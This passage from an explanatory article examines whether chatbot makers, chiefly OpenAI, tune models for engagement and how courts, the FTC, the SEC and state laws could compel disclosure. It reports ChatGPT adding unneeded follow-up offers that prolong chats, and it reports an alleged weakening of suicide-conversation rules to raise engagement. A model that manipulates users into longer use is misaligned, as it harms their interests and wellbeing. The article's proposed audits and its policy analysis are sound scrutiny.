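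OpenAI's decision to cut the teasers doesn't show which measure decides, because its measures may not have conflicted. Some people who complained said they had stopped using ChatGPT. If many users did the same, fewer teasers would reduce messages per visit but increase retention, so a company that chose by daily return would have made the same change as one that chose by task success. The decision would be strong evidence for OpenAI's August 2025 statement if an A/B test had predicted a loss of daily users and OpenAI had released the update anyway. OpenAI has not published such a test.

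The problem also seems to have lasted beyond one update. In May, OpenAI said its newly released GPT-5.5 Instant avoided unnecessary follow-up questions when people asked for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. Either the behavior is hard to remove or OpenAI wanted to remove only part of it.

Outsiders could narrow down the explanations by sending each new version the same 1,000 questions and recording where the offers appear. An offer after a request to plan a wedding is probably useful, while an offer after "What is the capital of Australia?" mainly extends the chat. They could also compare accounts that see ads with accounts that don't, since an extra message can earn OpenAI money on an account with ads but mostly adds cost on one without. If both kinds of account ran the same model but teasers were much more common on those with ads, an accident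 of training would be an unlikely explanation. The company might still have given free users different instructions for some other reason, which only its records could show.

### Who can compel disclosure

Court cases have produced the best evidence about Meta, and plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed one of the first of these cases. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules for conversations about suicide in order to increase engagement. OpenAI denies that it is responsible for his death. Internal records could confirm or refute the claim about engagement, because a change to the rules leaves drafts, test results and messages between the people who approved it.

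So far the public has seen mainly the complaints, OpenAI's replies and users' own chat logs from these cases. The states' suit against Meta took 34 months to go from complaint to trial. At that pace, evidence from the first ChatGPT cases would reach a jury in 2028, although some courts move faster. A settlement can also end the public part of a case early. The Oakland trial was due to last about six weeks, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify, but Meta settled in the second week. The 42 attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 can demand documents before they sue, but the public may not see OpenAI's answers unless a case follows.

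The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Microsoft or Anthropic. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. Truthful answers should reveal at least some of the measures they use for their products.

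The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry yet. Its earlier study of social media and video services took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. That report mostly described the companies as a group. A similar report on chatbots might reveal that some companies choose between models based on minutes of use, without naming those companies.

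Securities regulators have the most influence over figures for investors. Under 2020 guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a company that publishes a key metric should define it and explain how it is calculated and how management uses it. Because of this guidance, SpaceX's filing already includes Grok's monthly user count, and Anthropic's includes a revenue retention figure. OpenAI will have to explain its metrics if it goes ahead with its planned listing.

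Large public companies also have to describe how they set their top executives' pay, including the measures that determine bonuses, which would reveal any bonus tied to a growth goal. The rules don't require a company to publish A/B tests or the rewards it uses in training, unless these become important to investors. A company could therefore comply fully without revealing whether it chose its latest model based on how many users came back each day.

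State laws on companion chatbots regulate safety features more than metrics. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind people during long conversations that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. From July 2027, it will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

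These laws have produced reminders for users, but no public records of how companies choose their models. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage more use, which might have forced them to examine whether their training had such effects. Lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill. Counting crisis referrals won't force companies to examine their training. The count is also ambiguous, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when the chatbot gets better at noticing them.

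A court or regulator could learn more from a list of every candidate model a company tested over two years than from every document that mentions engagement, most of which would be emails and slides. For each model, the list would include the scorecard managers saw, their decision and the reason they gave. It would have only 100 rows if the company released five major updates a year and tested ten candidates for each. Meta already has to document its reasons when it decides against redesigning its interruptions for teenagers.
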